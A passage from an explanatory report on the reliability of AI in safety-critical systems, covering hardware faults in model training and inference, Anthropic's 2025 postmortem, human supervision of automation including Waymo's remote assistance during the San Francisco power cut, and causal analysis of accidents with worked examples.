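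When the team trained models from scratch, the training error, which developers watch to check that training is going well, was almost identical on faulty and healthy machines, but the weights drifted apart. The team also trained an existing model further on sets of multiple-choice questions. On most faulty machines, it did about as well as on a healthy one, and its answers changed no more than reshuffling the training data would have changed them. On one machine, however, the training error jumped near the end, and a model that should have answered about 91 per cent of the questions in one test correctly got none right.

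A manufacturer would easily notice a collapse like that in its pedestrian detector. It would have much more trouble noticing that the detector now misses different pedestrians if the total number of misses stayed the same. The manufacturer would also copy the corrupted weights into every car, and checking that each car holds an exact copy would not reveal the corruption.

Checking for these errors can make them rarer. One machine produced errors at every training step when Ma and colleagues compared results once per step, but very few when they compared results after each part of the calculation. They think the extra comparisons left the processors less busy, so the defect had less effect. A manufacturer that tests its hardware under light load could pass a faulty processor for the same reason.

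In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead added errors to the training of two small language models, so they could choose where each error occurred. In most parts of the calculation, an error disturbed training immediately, but the effect then faded. Errors in the *queries* and *keys*, the numbers a language model uses to work out which words are relevant to each other, hardly showed at first but did the most lasting damage. To catch these errors, Xia and colleagues calculate the queries and keys twice and compare the results. In tests on two larger models, this check, combined with protection that needs less computation for the rest of the calculation, kept training close to normal and slowed it by 1.65 to 6.76 per cent.

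In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) look for suspicious changes to a model's weights and repeat the last training step when they find one. This worked on models with up to 1.3 billion weights, though they note that some corruption looks like harmless numerical noise.

Repeating a calculation on the same chip works well against momentary errors, the only kind Xia and colleagues studied, but a chip with a permanent defect may give the same wrong answer twice. Ma and colleagues, whose machines had real defects, suggest repeating part of the work on a spare machine. They also tried adding checksums to large multiplications, but these did not detect the errors reliably.

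### Differences in arithmetic

Hardware that works correctly can also give varying results. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A neural network adds up millions of numbers, and the fastest order for adding them depends on the *batch size*, the number of requests the processor handles together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which a language model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The model was set always to choose the most likely next word, so it should have given the same answer every time, but it gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical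 for the first 102 *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

When the researchers made the order of addition independent of the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, their improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this work to make results repeatable in SGLang, a program for running language models.

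In the braking example, engineers might process images from one camera at a time in the laboratory, while the car processes images from three together. The detector's confidence score for a pedestrian might then change from 0.501 to 0.499. If the detector reports only people who score above 0.5, it will no longer report that pedestrian. This will rarely affect whether the car stops, because a pedestrian who is borderline in one image will usually be clearer in the next. The change could cause more trouble after an accident, if investigators replay the recordings and cannot reproduce the detector's output.

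### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, users of Claude, a family of language models, began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping faults. The company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's TPUs.

From 5 August, the earliest fault sent 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer texts. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed work among its servers, and the proportion of misrouted requests rose to 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had much worse results than others.

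A configuration error on the TPU servers on 25 August caused another fault. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely, so some people who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

The remaining fault involved the *compiler*, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. To choose the next word, Claude calculates a probability for each candidate and picks from the most likely ones. Anthropic's code used 16-bit numbers for this, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Two operations could then identify different words as the most likely, and the code sometimes excluded the word that actually had the highest probability.

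Anthropic had noticed missing words in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, it corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which it thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the likeliest words. For certain batch sizes, that method returned completely wrong results on TPUs, although the same code worked on ordinary processors. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after the method and whether engineers had switched on debugging tools.

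Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A car could have a similar problem. If the braking controller keeps tracking a pedestrian when the detector misses them in a few images, test drives will still go well as the detector gets worse, but the controller will have less margin for a difficult case. Engineers should therefore record the detector's misses as well as whether the car stops.

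The symptoms also varied between platforms, so the complaints looked random, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. Anthropic switched to an exact but slightly slower method for finding the most likely words, and said it would test quality continuously on its live systems. This is the company's own account, and it has no measurement of how much worse the answers were. But it includes specific dates and mechanisms, and Anthropic admits in it that the company relied too heavily on tests with noisy results.

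### Defences against hardware faults

Most defences work best when a wrong value is obviously implausible, such as an oil temperature of 900 degrees. They work less well when a detector misses a pedestrian, because its list of detections still looks normal.

*Redundancy* means having more than one component do the same job. If the car runs the detector on two processors and compares their lists, it can catch an error in either one. It will not catch errors from a compiler bug, an overheated compartment or corrupted weights that affect both. Using two types of chip removes some of these common causes, but rounding differences may then produce different results for a borderline pedestrian even when both processors are working correctly. Engineers can allow for small differences, but this may let small errors through. When only one list includes a particular person, the controller has to risk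 either missing a pedestrian or stopping needlessly, as it does when two different detectors disagree.

A *range check* rejects impossible values, such as a pedestrian moving at 200 km/h. It would accept a pedestrian's position that was wrong by 0.7 metres because of the loose camera, and it would also accept an empty list. Comparing each list with earlier ones is more useful, because a person 20 metres away cannot vanish in a tenth of a second. But a person can step behind a van, so this check also depends on the detector reporting hidden areas. It also cannot reveal that the detector has missed someone it has never found.

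A *watchdog timer* is a simple circuit that counts down and restarts the processor if it reaches zero. A working program keeps resetting the countdown, so the restart happens only if the program freezes. The timer will not detect a program that produces wrong answers on time, and it may miss a slow one. A one-second countdown would miss the hot processor's 0.6-second delay. A half-second countdown would catch it, but might also restart a detector that was slow only because the street was crowded, leaving the car without detections while the program loaded. A gentler method is for the controller to check the age of each image and slow the car down when the images are too old.

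The car can also run the detector on a stored picture of a pedestrian every few seconds. This test would quickly reveal damage as severe as that in the GPUHammer experiments, where the models became almost useless. It would probably miss a defect that appears only under heavy load, or one that affects only the detection of people pushing bicycles.

Engineers can test how well these defences work by *fault injection*, which means deliberately causing faults. They cannot try every fault. A detector with 50 million 16-bit weights has 800 million bits, and flipping them one at a time, at one second per test, would take about 25 years. If engineers flip 10,000 randomly chosen bits, one at a time, and the detector misses no pedestrians, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 bits in 10,000 are dangerous, at least for the images they used. That could still be up to 240,000 dangerous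 bits, and an attacker would not choose bits at random. Ma and colleagues also warn that simulated faults may differ from those in real hardware.

Engineers can avoid part of this problem by injecting the effect of a fault instead of the fault itself. For example, they could delete a pedestrian from the detector's list for five images in a row and see whether the car still stops. At ten images a second, the gap lasts half a second and can delay braking by up to 7.5 metres at the speed used above. The test is the same whether a flipped bit, a compiler bug or an intruder causes the gap, so engineers can use it to decide how much spare distance the car needs. They still need hardware data to estimate how often such gaps will occur and how long they will last.

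## How people and automation affect each other

Automatic checks on the detector's list won't resolve every case, so the driverless car still sometimes needs its remote assistant. Many designers keep a person in a similar role to watch the automation or take over from it, and safety analysts often count that person as another barrier against accidents. How well the barrier works depends partly on the automation, which determines what the person sees, how much practice they get and how long they have to act.

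### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator. The operator is left with the hardest work, usually monitoring the automation and taking over when it cannot handle a situation.

Bainbridge cited research in which even well-motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. Uber gave its operator in Tempe this kind of monitoring task.

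Operators also lose skills they do not use. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant had learned by running it by hand, which their successors would never do. She concluded that the most reliable automation may require the most spending on training, because its operators rarely intervene.

Pilots who rely on automation retain some flying skills better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots mostly handled the controls well, even if they seldom flew by hand, but they had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. An airline that tests only how smoothly its pilots fly could therefore miss the skills they are losing.

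Time is another limit. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers needed about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 38 metres in that time, while the car in the braking example needs only 21 metres to stop if it brakes promptly.

A remote assistant also has to wait for the video. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. A signal to a centre abroad and back takes half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels nearly seven metres. The assistant's reaction time adds to this delay. Waymo therefore does not use assistants for emergency braking. They answer questions from the car, and its software can accept or reject their advice.

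### Too much trust and too little

People can rely on automation when it is wrong (*misuse*) or ignore it when it is right (*disuse*). *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a way to look for both during design. Analysts draw the person's steps and the machine's steps side by side. At each point where information passes between the two, the analysts consider how the machine's output could be unsuitable and how the person might use it in a way the designer did not intend.

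Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented program that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers when an aircraft asks to land unexpectedly. If the recommendation keeps changing, or takes too long to understand, a busy controller may start to ignore it, and another may follow it without understanding it. Because one fault can cause both errors, telling controllers to trust the program more, or to trust it less, would not solve the problem. The designers could instead keep each recommendation on the screen until a new one is clearly better. Larwood and colleagues did not test the method on a real system, so they do not show how many problems it would find.

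### How engineers model mode confusion

Complex automation often has several *modes*, and the same action can have different effects in each. *Mode confusion* is a person's mistaken belief about what state the automation is in and what it will do next. In July 2013, the pilot of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 pulled the thrust levers back to idle while approaching San Francisco. This put the autothrottle, which normally maintains the chosen speed, into a mode where it did not adjust the engines. The pilot thought the autothrottle would still keep the aircraft from getting too slow. The aircraft hit a seawall short of the runway, and three passengers died.

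Engineers can search a design for such misunderstandings. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) describes the machine and the operator's mental model of it each as a set of states, with events that move it from one state to another. A program called a *model checker* then tries the possible sequences of events and reports any that lead to a point where the two no longer match.

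In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani and Heymann classify events by what the operator can see. The operator recognises an *observed* event, cannot tell a *masked* event from certain others, and does not notice an *unobserved* event. After an unobserved event, the machine is in a new state but the operator believes it is still in the old one.

Suppose the driverless car can be driving, waiting or creeping. A waiting car stands still, while a creeping car rolls forward at walking pace to see past an obstacle. The manufacturer added creeping in an update to stop cars from blocking the road when the operations centre is busy, but the assistant knows only about driving and waiting.

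| Event | Change in the car | Change in the assistant's belief |
|---|---|---|
| The car sends a request | Driving to waiting | Driving to waiting |
| The assistant answers "proceed" | Waiting or creeping to driving | Waiting to driving |
| The assistant answers "wait" | None | None |
| 20 seconds pass without an answer | Waiting to creeping | None |
| The car's view clears | Creeping to driving | None |
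| The car's view stays blocked | Creeping to waiting | None |

The search begins with the car driving and the assistant believing that it is. After a request, the car waits, and she knows it is waiting. If she does not answer within 20 seconds, the car starts creeping while she still believes it is stopped. She sees a child behind a parked van and answers "wait". The programmers defined "wait" as "make no change", so the car keeps rolling towards the child.

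If the view clears instead, the car drives off, but the assistant thinks it is still waiting for an answer to its last request. The car's next request therefore surprises the assistant. Three car states and two beliefs make six possible pairs. The search reaches four of them, and the assistant's belief is wrong in two of those four.

Degani and Heymann require a mental model to pass two tests. It must allow for every event the operator can observe, and it must never lead the operator to confuse conditions they need to tell apart to do the task. The operator's model fails the first test in the example of the unexpected request and the second in that of the creeping car.

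The manufacturer could show "creeping" on the assistant's screen, but she would have to notice it. A stronger remedy is to make "wait" stop the car in every state, so that her answer is safe even if her belief is wrong. The engineers can then repeat the search to check that the new design has not created another dangerous pair.

Real automation is too complicated to check by hand. Twenty switches with two positions each have more than a million combinations. Rushby applied the method to an MD-88 airliner whose crew had unknowingly cancelled the autopilot's instruction to level off by adjusting the rate of climb.

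Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu review this research in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* and describe such checks as proofs about an "appropriately scaled" model. The operator's mental model is usually the least certain part of it. Operators give different answers in interviews, and a training manual describes only what the company wanted them to learn. A model checker also doesn't estimate how likely a confusion is. A pedestrian detector has no short list of states, so engineers can check the modes of the car around it but not everything the detector might miss.

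Even a rough mental model is useful, however, because a confusion that follows from the training manual could affect anyone who learned from it. Rushby also argued that most such surprises come from automation so badly designed that no reasonable mental model would predict its behaviour. If so, retraining operators would be a poor remedy.

### Remote assistance as a queue

An assistant who understands the car may still have too many cars to help. Engineers can model this as a *queue*. Suppose an operations centre has 15 assistants for 1,000 cars. Each car sends a request every two hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. The centre receives 500 requests an hour and can answer 15 × 60 = 900. If the requests arrive at random, the standard queueing formula predicts that fewer than 3 in 100 requests will have to wait.

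A power cut then puts the traffic lights out, and each car starts sending ten requests an hour. At that rate 10,000 requests arrive in an hour, and the backlog grows by 9,100. It can't keep growing this fast, because a car that is waiting for one answer does not send another request. When w cars are waiting, their number changes at an hourly rate of

10(1,000 − w) − 900.

This is zero when w = 910, so the queue settles with about 910 cars standing still, each for about an hour, and 90 moving. If the queue started empty, more than 800 cars would be standing still within 15 minutes.

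Managers might have little warning of this, because on an ordinary day the assistants are busy for just over half their time. The overload begins when each car sends more than 0.9 requests an hour, less than twice the usual number. Answering 10,000 requests an hour would take at least 167 assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on other days. It would be cheaper to use one answer for many cars. For example, once an assistant has confirmed that the lights at a junction are out, that answer could be sent to every car nearby.

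In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars. If each request took a minute and every car was in service, they could answer 1.4 requests per car per hour. Outsiders cannot tell how close this is to the actual demand. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies he questioned, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

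### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to a human assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

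Wang (2026), in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, reports that city officials used Waymo's data to count nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably counted the same stoppages, and one car could have stopped several times. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation.

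The surge also delayed answers on the hotline that firefighters and police use to have a car moved. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and once waited 53 minutes. Cars were also blocking one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that the assistants may have needed to move particular cars first to free the others, which is difficult if the company handles each car separately.

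Waymo was still carrying passengers at 4 p.m. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine, and the company paused the service at 6 p.m., according to Mass Transit (2026). Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

His distinction is useful, though the software sent the requests that overloaded the assistants. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and says they worked in smaller power cuts. Asking a person is the cautious choice for one car at a dark junction, but it can block the streets when hundreds of cars do it at once. Engineers who tested one car at a time would not have seen this, but they could have predicted it by estimating how many requests the fleet would send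 in a power cut.

Waymo responded partly by making its cars less dependent on people. It began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less delay. At a city hearing in March 2026, it said it had also trained its hotline staff further and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. It declined to say how many cars each assistant covers or when it would have more capacity, according to SFCTA, so the city could not check whether the changes would be enough.

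Waymo paused its service in November 2026 on the day its cars again got stuck on flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). It suspended the service before the next storm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Withdrawing the cars early prevents a surge of requests only if someone can forecast the emergency. Koopman has called for proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). In the constructed example above, managers would have only a few minutes to act, so a rule that automatically stops new trips when waiting times rise would be safer than waiting for headquarters to decide.

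### Experiments with AI advice

Most experiments on people and AI look at one person making one decision with plenty of time. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 of them. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small but statistically significant.

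Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was better at the task. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. The people overruled the AI too often when it was right. In another experiment, on identifying birds in photographs, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. People who are good at a task may also be better at judging when to accept advice about it.

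These averages do not show whether supervision makes a system safer, because a person who slightly lowers overall accuracy may still catch the few errors that would kill somebody. To find out, researchers have to examine what people do when the AI is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced group was right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced group was less affected, but its accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

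Training people to question AI does not necessarily stop its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. All worked on six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. The researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half the doctors. These doctors scored about 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The trial was small, and written cases leave out much of what a doctor could learn from a real patient. It also had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done better on their own.

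AI may affect people's work even when it is switched off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel during an examination. The doctors found at least one *adenoma*, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

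The doctors may have come to rely on the highlighting and searched less carefully without it. However, this was not a randomised trial, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. The centres also carried out more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382 compared with 795), and tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer growths anyway. Three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill, so a change in habits seems more likely than a lasting loss of ability. Researchers could test this by withdrawing the AI for several months to see whether detection recovers.

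### Is a person an independent safeguard?

The imagined fault tree for Uber's test car treated the operator's errors as independent of the software's. The mammography results show that this assumption can underestimate how often both fail. Suppose an AI system is wrong in one case in ten. The least experienced radiologists were wrong about 20 per cent of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct. An analyst who multiplied the two figures would estimate that the AI and the radiologist are both wrong in 2 per cent of cases. But the radiologists were wrong about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was wrong, so the true figure is 8 per cent.

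The San Francisco power cut was a common cause, like the slush on the car's sensors. It increased both the number of cars that needed help and the time assistants took to answer. An analyst who calculated the chance of a slow answer using data from ordinary days would have missed this.

A person can also turn a safe situation into a dangerous one. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and nobody was hurt. The investigation is still open.

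The office of Senator Edward J. Markey notes that all seven companies had said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The incident casts doubt on this, for a reason that may apply more widely. A car requests help because its software is uncertain, so the software may have no good grounds for rejecting a wrong answer. The office also considers whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence might explain the mistake. A slow connection seems unlikely to have mattered much, because the car was stationary and the assistant was in Michigan. Waymo could require a second assistant to agree before a car passes a vehicle that may be a school bus, but this would give the assistants more work and make the traffic behind wait longer.

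Supervisors can appear more reliable than they are. If "proceed" is the right answer 99 times in 100, a robotaxi company's remote assistant who always answers "proceed" without looking at the video will be right 99 per cent of the time. Someone who approves AI-written code without reading it can appear reliable for the same reason. To measure whether supervisors are paying attention, an employer has to check how they respond when the machine is wrong. Some airports do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. A robotaxi company could send its assistants recorded scenes in which "proceed" would be dangerous.

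### When supervision helps

Human supervision works best when the system can stay safe while the person thinks. A car stopped at the kerb can usually wait for an answer, but one approaching a pedestrian at 50 km/h can't. The person should also have information that the machine lacks. An assistant can add some by phoning the police about a closed road, but may repeat the detector's mistake when looking at the same dark, blurred image.

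Breast cancer screening in Sweden shows how dividing work well between people and AI can help. In the MASAI trial (Hernström et al., 2025), an AI system rated the risk in each woman's X-rays and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the low-risk images, and two read the high-risk ones. Among nearly 106,000 women, this method found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read every image without AI. It also reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent, with about the same rate of false alarms. The AI directed the radiologists' attention to the high-risk images instead of leaving them to watch for its rare mistakes. However, they were still vulnerable to wrong advice, and some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm.

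Designers can also keep a person's mistake from causing an accident. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) proposes such a design for refuelling ships with hydrogen, which can explode if it leaks into a closed room. An AI system predicts how the gas will spread and shows the operators how certain each prediction is, so they can act early. A separate, conventional controller automatically stops the refuelling if the gas reaches the lowest concentration at which it can burn. If the operators trust a prediction that is too optimistic, the result is usually an expensive shutdown rather than an explosion.

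In tests on recorded leaks, the predicted concentrations were nearly as accurate as the sensors. The recordings came from an experimental channel, not a ship, and Flehmig and colleagues did not test whether operators made better decisions with the predictions. In this design, the AI system and the shutdown controller use the same sensor readings. If a sensor read too low, operators might see a reassuring prediction while the shutdown came too late. The shutdown would need its own sensors to be a more independent safeguard.

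## Causal models of accidents with several possible causes

After a crash, investigators may suspect the brakes, the software, an intruder and the remote assistant, and more than one of them may have contributed. Comparing accident statistics for cars with and without a suspected fault is misleading if something else affects both the fault and the number of crashes.

### How a hidden factor distorts accident rates

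Suppose a manufacturer fits a new brake to some of its driverless cars and sends most of those cars to the city centre, where pedestrians step out with less warning. Cars with the new brake face 1,000 emergencies, 900 of them in the centre, and hit someone in 91. Cars with the old brake also face 1,000 emergencies, but only 100 in the centre, and hit someone in 33, so the new brake looks almost three times as dangerous as the old one.

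Within each district, the new brake is safer. In the centre, the collision rate is 10 per cent with the new brake and 15 per cent with the old. In the suburbs, the rates are 1 and 2 per cent. Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

The manufacturer can correct the comparison by calculating the rate each brake would have if half its emergencies had happened in the centre, which is the proportion for both brakes combined. This gives 5.5 per cent for the new brake and 8.5 per cent for the old. The correction, called the *back-door adjustment*, requires a record of where each emergency happened.

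Splitting the data further does not always help. If the manufacturer compared only emergencies in which the cars had slowed to the same speed, it would hide most of the new brake's benefit, because the brake works by slowing the car. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, has argued that investigators cannot choose what to adjust for from the data alone and also need to know what causes what. In *Causal inference in statistics*, he blames the long confusion over Simpson's paradox on statisticians' reluctance to talk about causes.

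### Bayesian networks

Fault trees can include some shared causes. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) describes a program that lets engineers add a common cause, such as debris from a burst engine, but treats all other faults as independent. *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) handles fault trees that share components by analysing each possible state of those components separately.

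A *Bayesian network* can represent dependence more generally. It is a diagram in which arrows connect variables, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. Portinale and Bobbio (2013), in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*, show how to convert any fault tree into such a network. Each gate becomes a table of zeros and ones. For an AND gate, the probability of failure is one if all the inputs have failed and zero otherwise. Analysts can then replace these values with other probabilities where a gate is too simple. For example, if a spare power supply is available 30 per cent of the time, losing both regular supplies stops the system with a probability of 0.7.

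Portinale and Bobbio's main example is an industrial controller with three processing channels and two power supplies. A failing power supply can produce excess voltage and damage the processors, so power supply failures and processor failures are not independent. They draw an arrow from each supply to each processor. Excess voltage from one supply disables a processor with probability two-thirds, and from both supplies with probability eight-ninths.

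Analysts can also use a Bayesian network to estimate which components are likely to have failed when a system fails. After 400,000 hours of operation, one of the controller's input units is slightly more likely to have failed than an output unit (10.6 per cent compared with 9.3). If the whole controller has failed, the output unit is the more likely of the two to have failed (20.4 per cent compared with 17.2), because the controller has more redundancy on the input side.

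Unlike the beta-factor model, the tables can describe a shared cause that makes failures more likely but not certain. *Algorithms for Bayesian network modeling and reliability inference of complex multistate systems* (2022) analyses a satellite antenna in which a shared cause occurs with a probability of 10.8 per cent. This cause raises one part's failure probability from 1.9 to 18.7 per cent and another's from 1.3 to 14.3 per cent. Overall, both parts fail together in about 0.31 per cent of cases, three times the product of their overall failure probabilities.

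### Causal graphs and do(x)

In a *causal graph*, an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second. The arrows in a Bayesian network do not have to be causal. For example, a network with an arrow from "wet road" to "rain" can give the correct probability of rain when the road is wet, but treating that arrow as causal would lead to the false conclusion that hosing the road can make it rain.

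Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, treats each arrow as part of a mechanism. An equation gives each variable's value from its direct causes and a random disturbance. To predict the effect of an intervention, written do(x), the analyst deletes the equation for the variable X, sets X to x and leaves the other equations unchanged. On the graph, this removes every arrow that points to X. For example, hosing a road makes it wet whatever the weather, so the wet road is no longer evidence of rain.

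Pearl distinguishes three levels of question, which Farahmand recommends to engineers:

| Level | In the braking example |
|---|---|
| Association | How often do cars with a faulty brake hit a pedestrian? |
| Intervention | How often would cars hit a pedestrian if the manufacturer repaired every brake? |
| Counterfactual | Would this car have missed this pedestrian if its brake had worked? |

An experiment can answer the second question but not always the third. Suppose cars hit someone in 10 per cent of trials whether a safety feature is on or off. The feature may do nothing, or it may prevent some collisions and cause an equal number of others. The experiment cannot distinguish between these, because nobody can run the same emergency on a real road once with the feature on and once with it off.

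### A suspect brake and an unobserved cyberattack

In Farahmand's example, a mechanical engineer and a computer engineer investigate a crash. They suspect the emergency braking system, because other cars that use it have had similar accidents. A security expert tells them that a cyberattack could have affected both the brake and the collision, but has no data on attacks. The engineers cannot run an experiment, because they would have to ask people to drive in traffic with a brake that may not work.

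His causal graph has four arrows. The brake affects the car's reaction to an obstacle, and the reaction affects whether there is a collision. The attack affects the brake and also affects the collision directly, for example by interfering with the steering.

Farahmand gives no figures, so these are invented, and they are much higher than real rates to keep the arithmetic simple. The obstacle is a pedestrian who steps into the car's path. An attack is under way in 20 per cent of these emergencies. The brake is faulty in 80 per cent of emergencies with an attack and 30 per cent of those without. The car fails to react properly 50 per cent of the time if the brake is faulty and 10 per cent of the time if it is not. Without an attack, the car hits the pedestrian 20 per cent of the time if it fails to react properly and 1 per cent of the time otherwise. With an attack, these figures rise to 50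 and 10 per cent.

In 10,000 emergencies, this gives:

| | Emergencies | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, faulty brake | 1,600 | 480 |
| Attack, sound brake | 400 | 56 |
| No attack, faulty brake | 2,400 | 252 |
| No attack, sound brake | 5,600 | 162 |

The investigators know only whether each car's brake was faulty. They see a collision rate of 18.3 per cent among cars with a faulty brake (732 out of 4,000) and 3.6 per cent among cars with a sound one (218 out of 6,000). But 40 per cent of the cars with faulty brakes were also under attack, compared with about 7 per cent of the others, and the attacks caused some of the extra collisions in ways that did not involve the brake fault.

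To find the effect of the brake alone, the analyst sets the brake's condition and leaves the attacks unchanged. If every brake were faulty, there would be 600 collisions in the 2,000 emergencies with an attack and 840 in the 8,000 without one, an overall rate of 14.4 per cent. If every brake were sound, there would be 280 and 232 collisions respectively, an overall rate of 5.1 per cent. The fault therefore makes a collision nearly three times as likely, not five times.

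This matters when the manufacturer decides what to fix. Repairing every brake would prevent about 438 of the 950 collisions. A manager who expected repaired cars to collide as rarely as those that already had sound brakes would predict that the repairs would prevent 586. Stopping every attack would prevent about 432, almost as many as repairing the brakes, which the observed rates don't show.

### Finding the brake's effect without data on attacks

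The calculation above uses the attack probabilities, which the investigators do not have. Farahmand's formula instead uses the car's reaction, which they can observe. The formula is Pearl's *front-door adjustment*, though Farahmand does not name it. Pearl illustrated it with smoking, where an unobserved gene might cause both a craving for nicotine and lung cancer. Researchers could still find the effect of smoking on cancer by measuring the tar in people's lungs, provided that smoking causes cancer only through the tar and the gene affects the tar only through smoking.

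For the car, write f for the condition of the brake and r for the reaction. The formula is

P(collision | do(f)) = Σ_r P(r | f) Σ_f′ P(collision | r, f′) P(f′),

where f′ runs over both brake conditions. It combines two effects that the investigators can estimate separately.

In this graph, an attack influences the reaction only through the brake, so the observed rates of failed reactions, 50 and 10 per cent, already give the correct effect of the brake on the reaction.

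The other is the effect of the reaction on the collision. Here the raw figures are misleading, because cars that fail to react are more likely to be under attack. But the attack is linked to the reaction only through the brake, so the investigators can remove the distortion by comparing cars whose brakes are in the same condition. Their records show:

| | Collision rate after a failed reaction | Collision rate otherwise |
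|---|---|---|
| Faulty brake | 32% | 4.6% |
| Sound brake | 22% | 1.6% |

Since 40 per cent of all the brakes are faulty, the averages are

0.4 × 0.32 + 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.26 after a failed reaction, and
0.4 × 0.046 + 0.6 × 0.016 = 0.028 otherwise.

Combining these with the reaction rates gives

0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.028 = 0.144 if every brake is faulty, and
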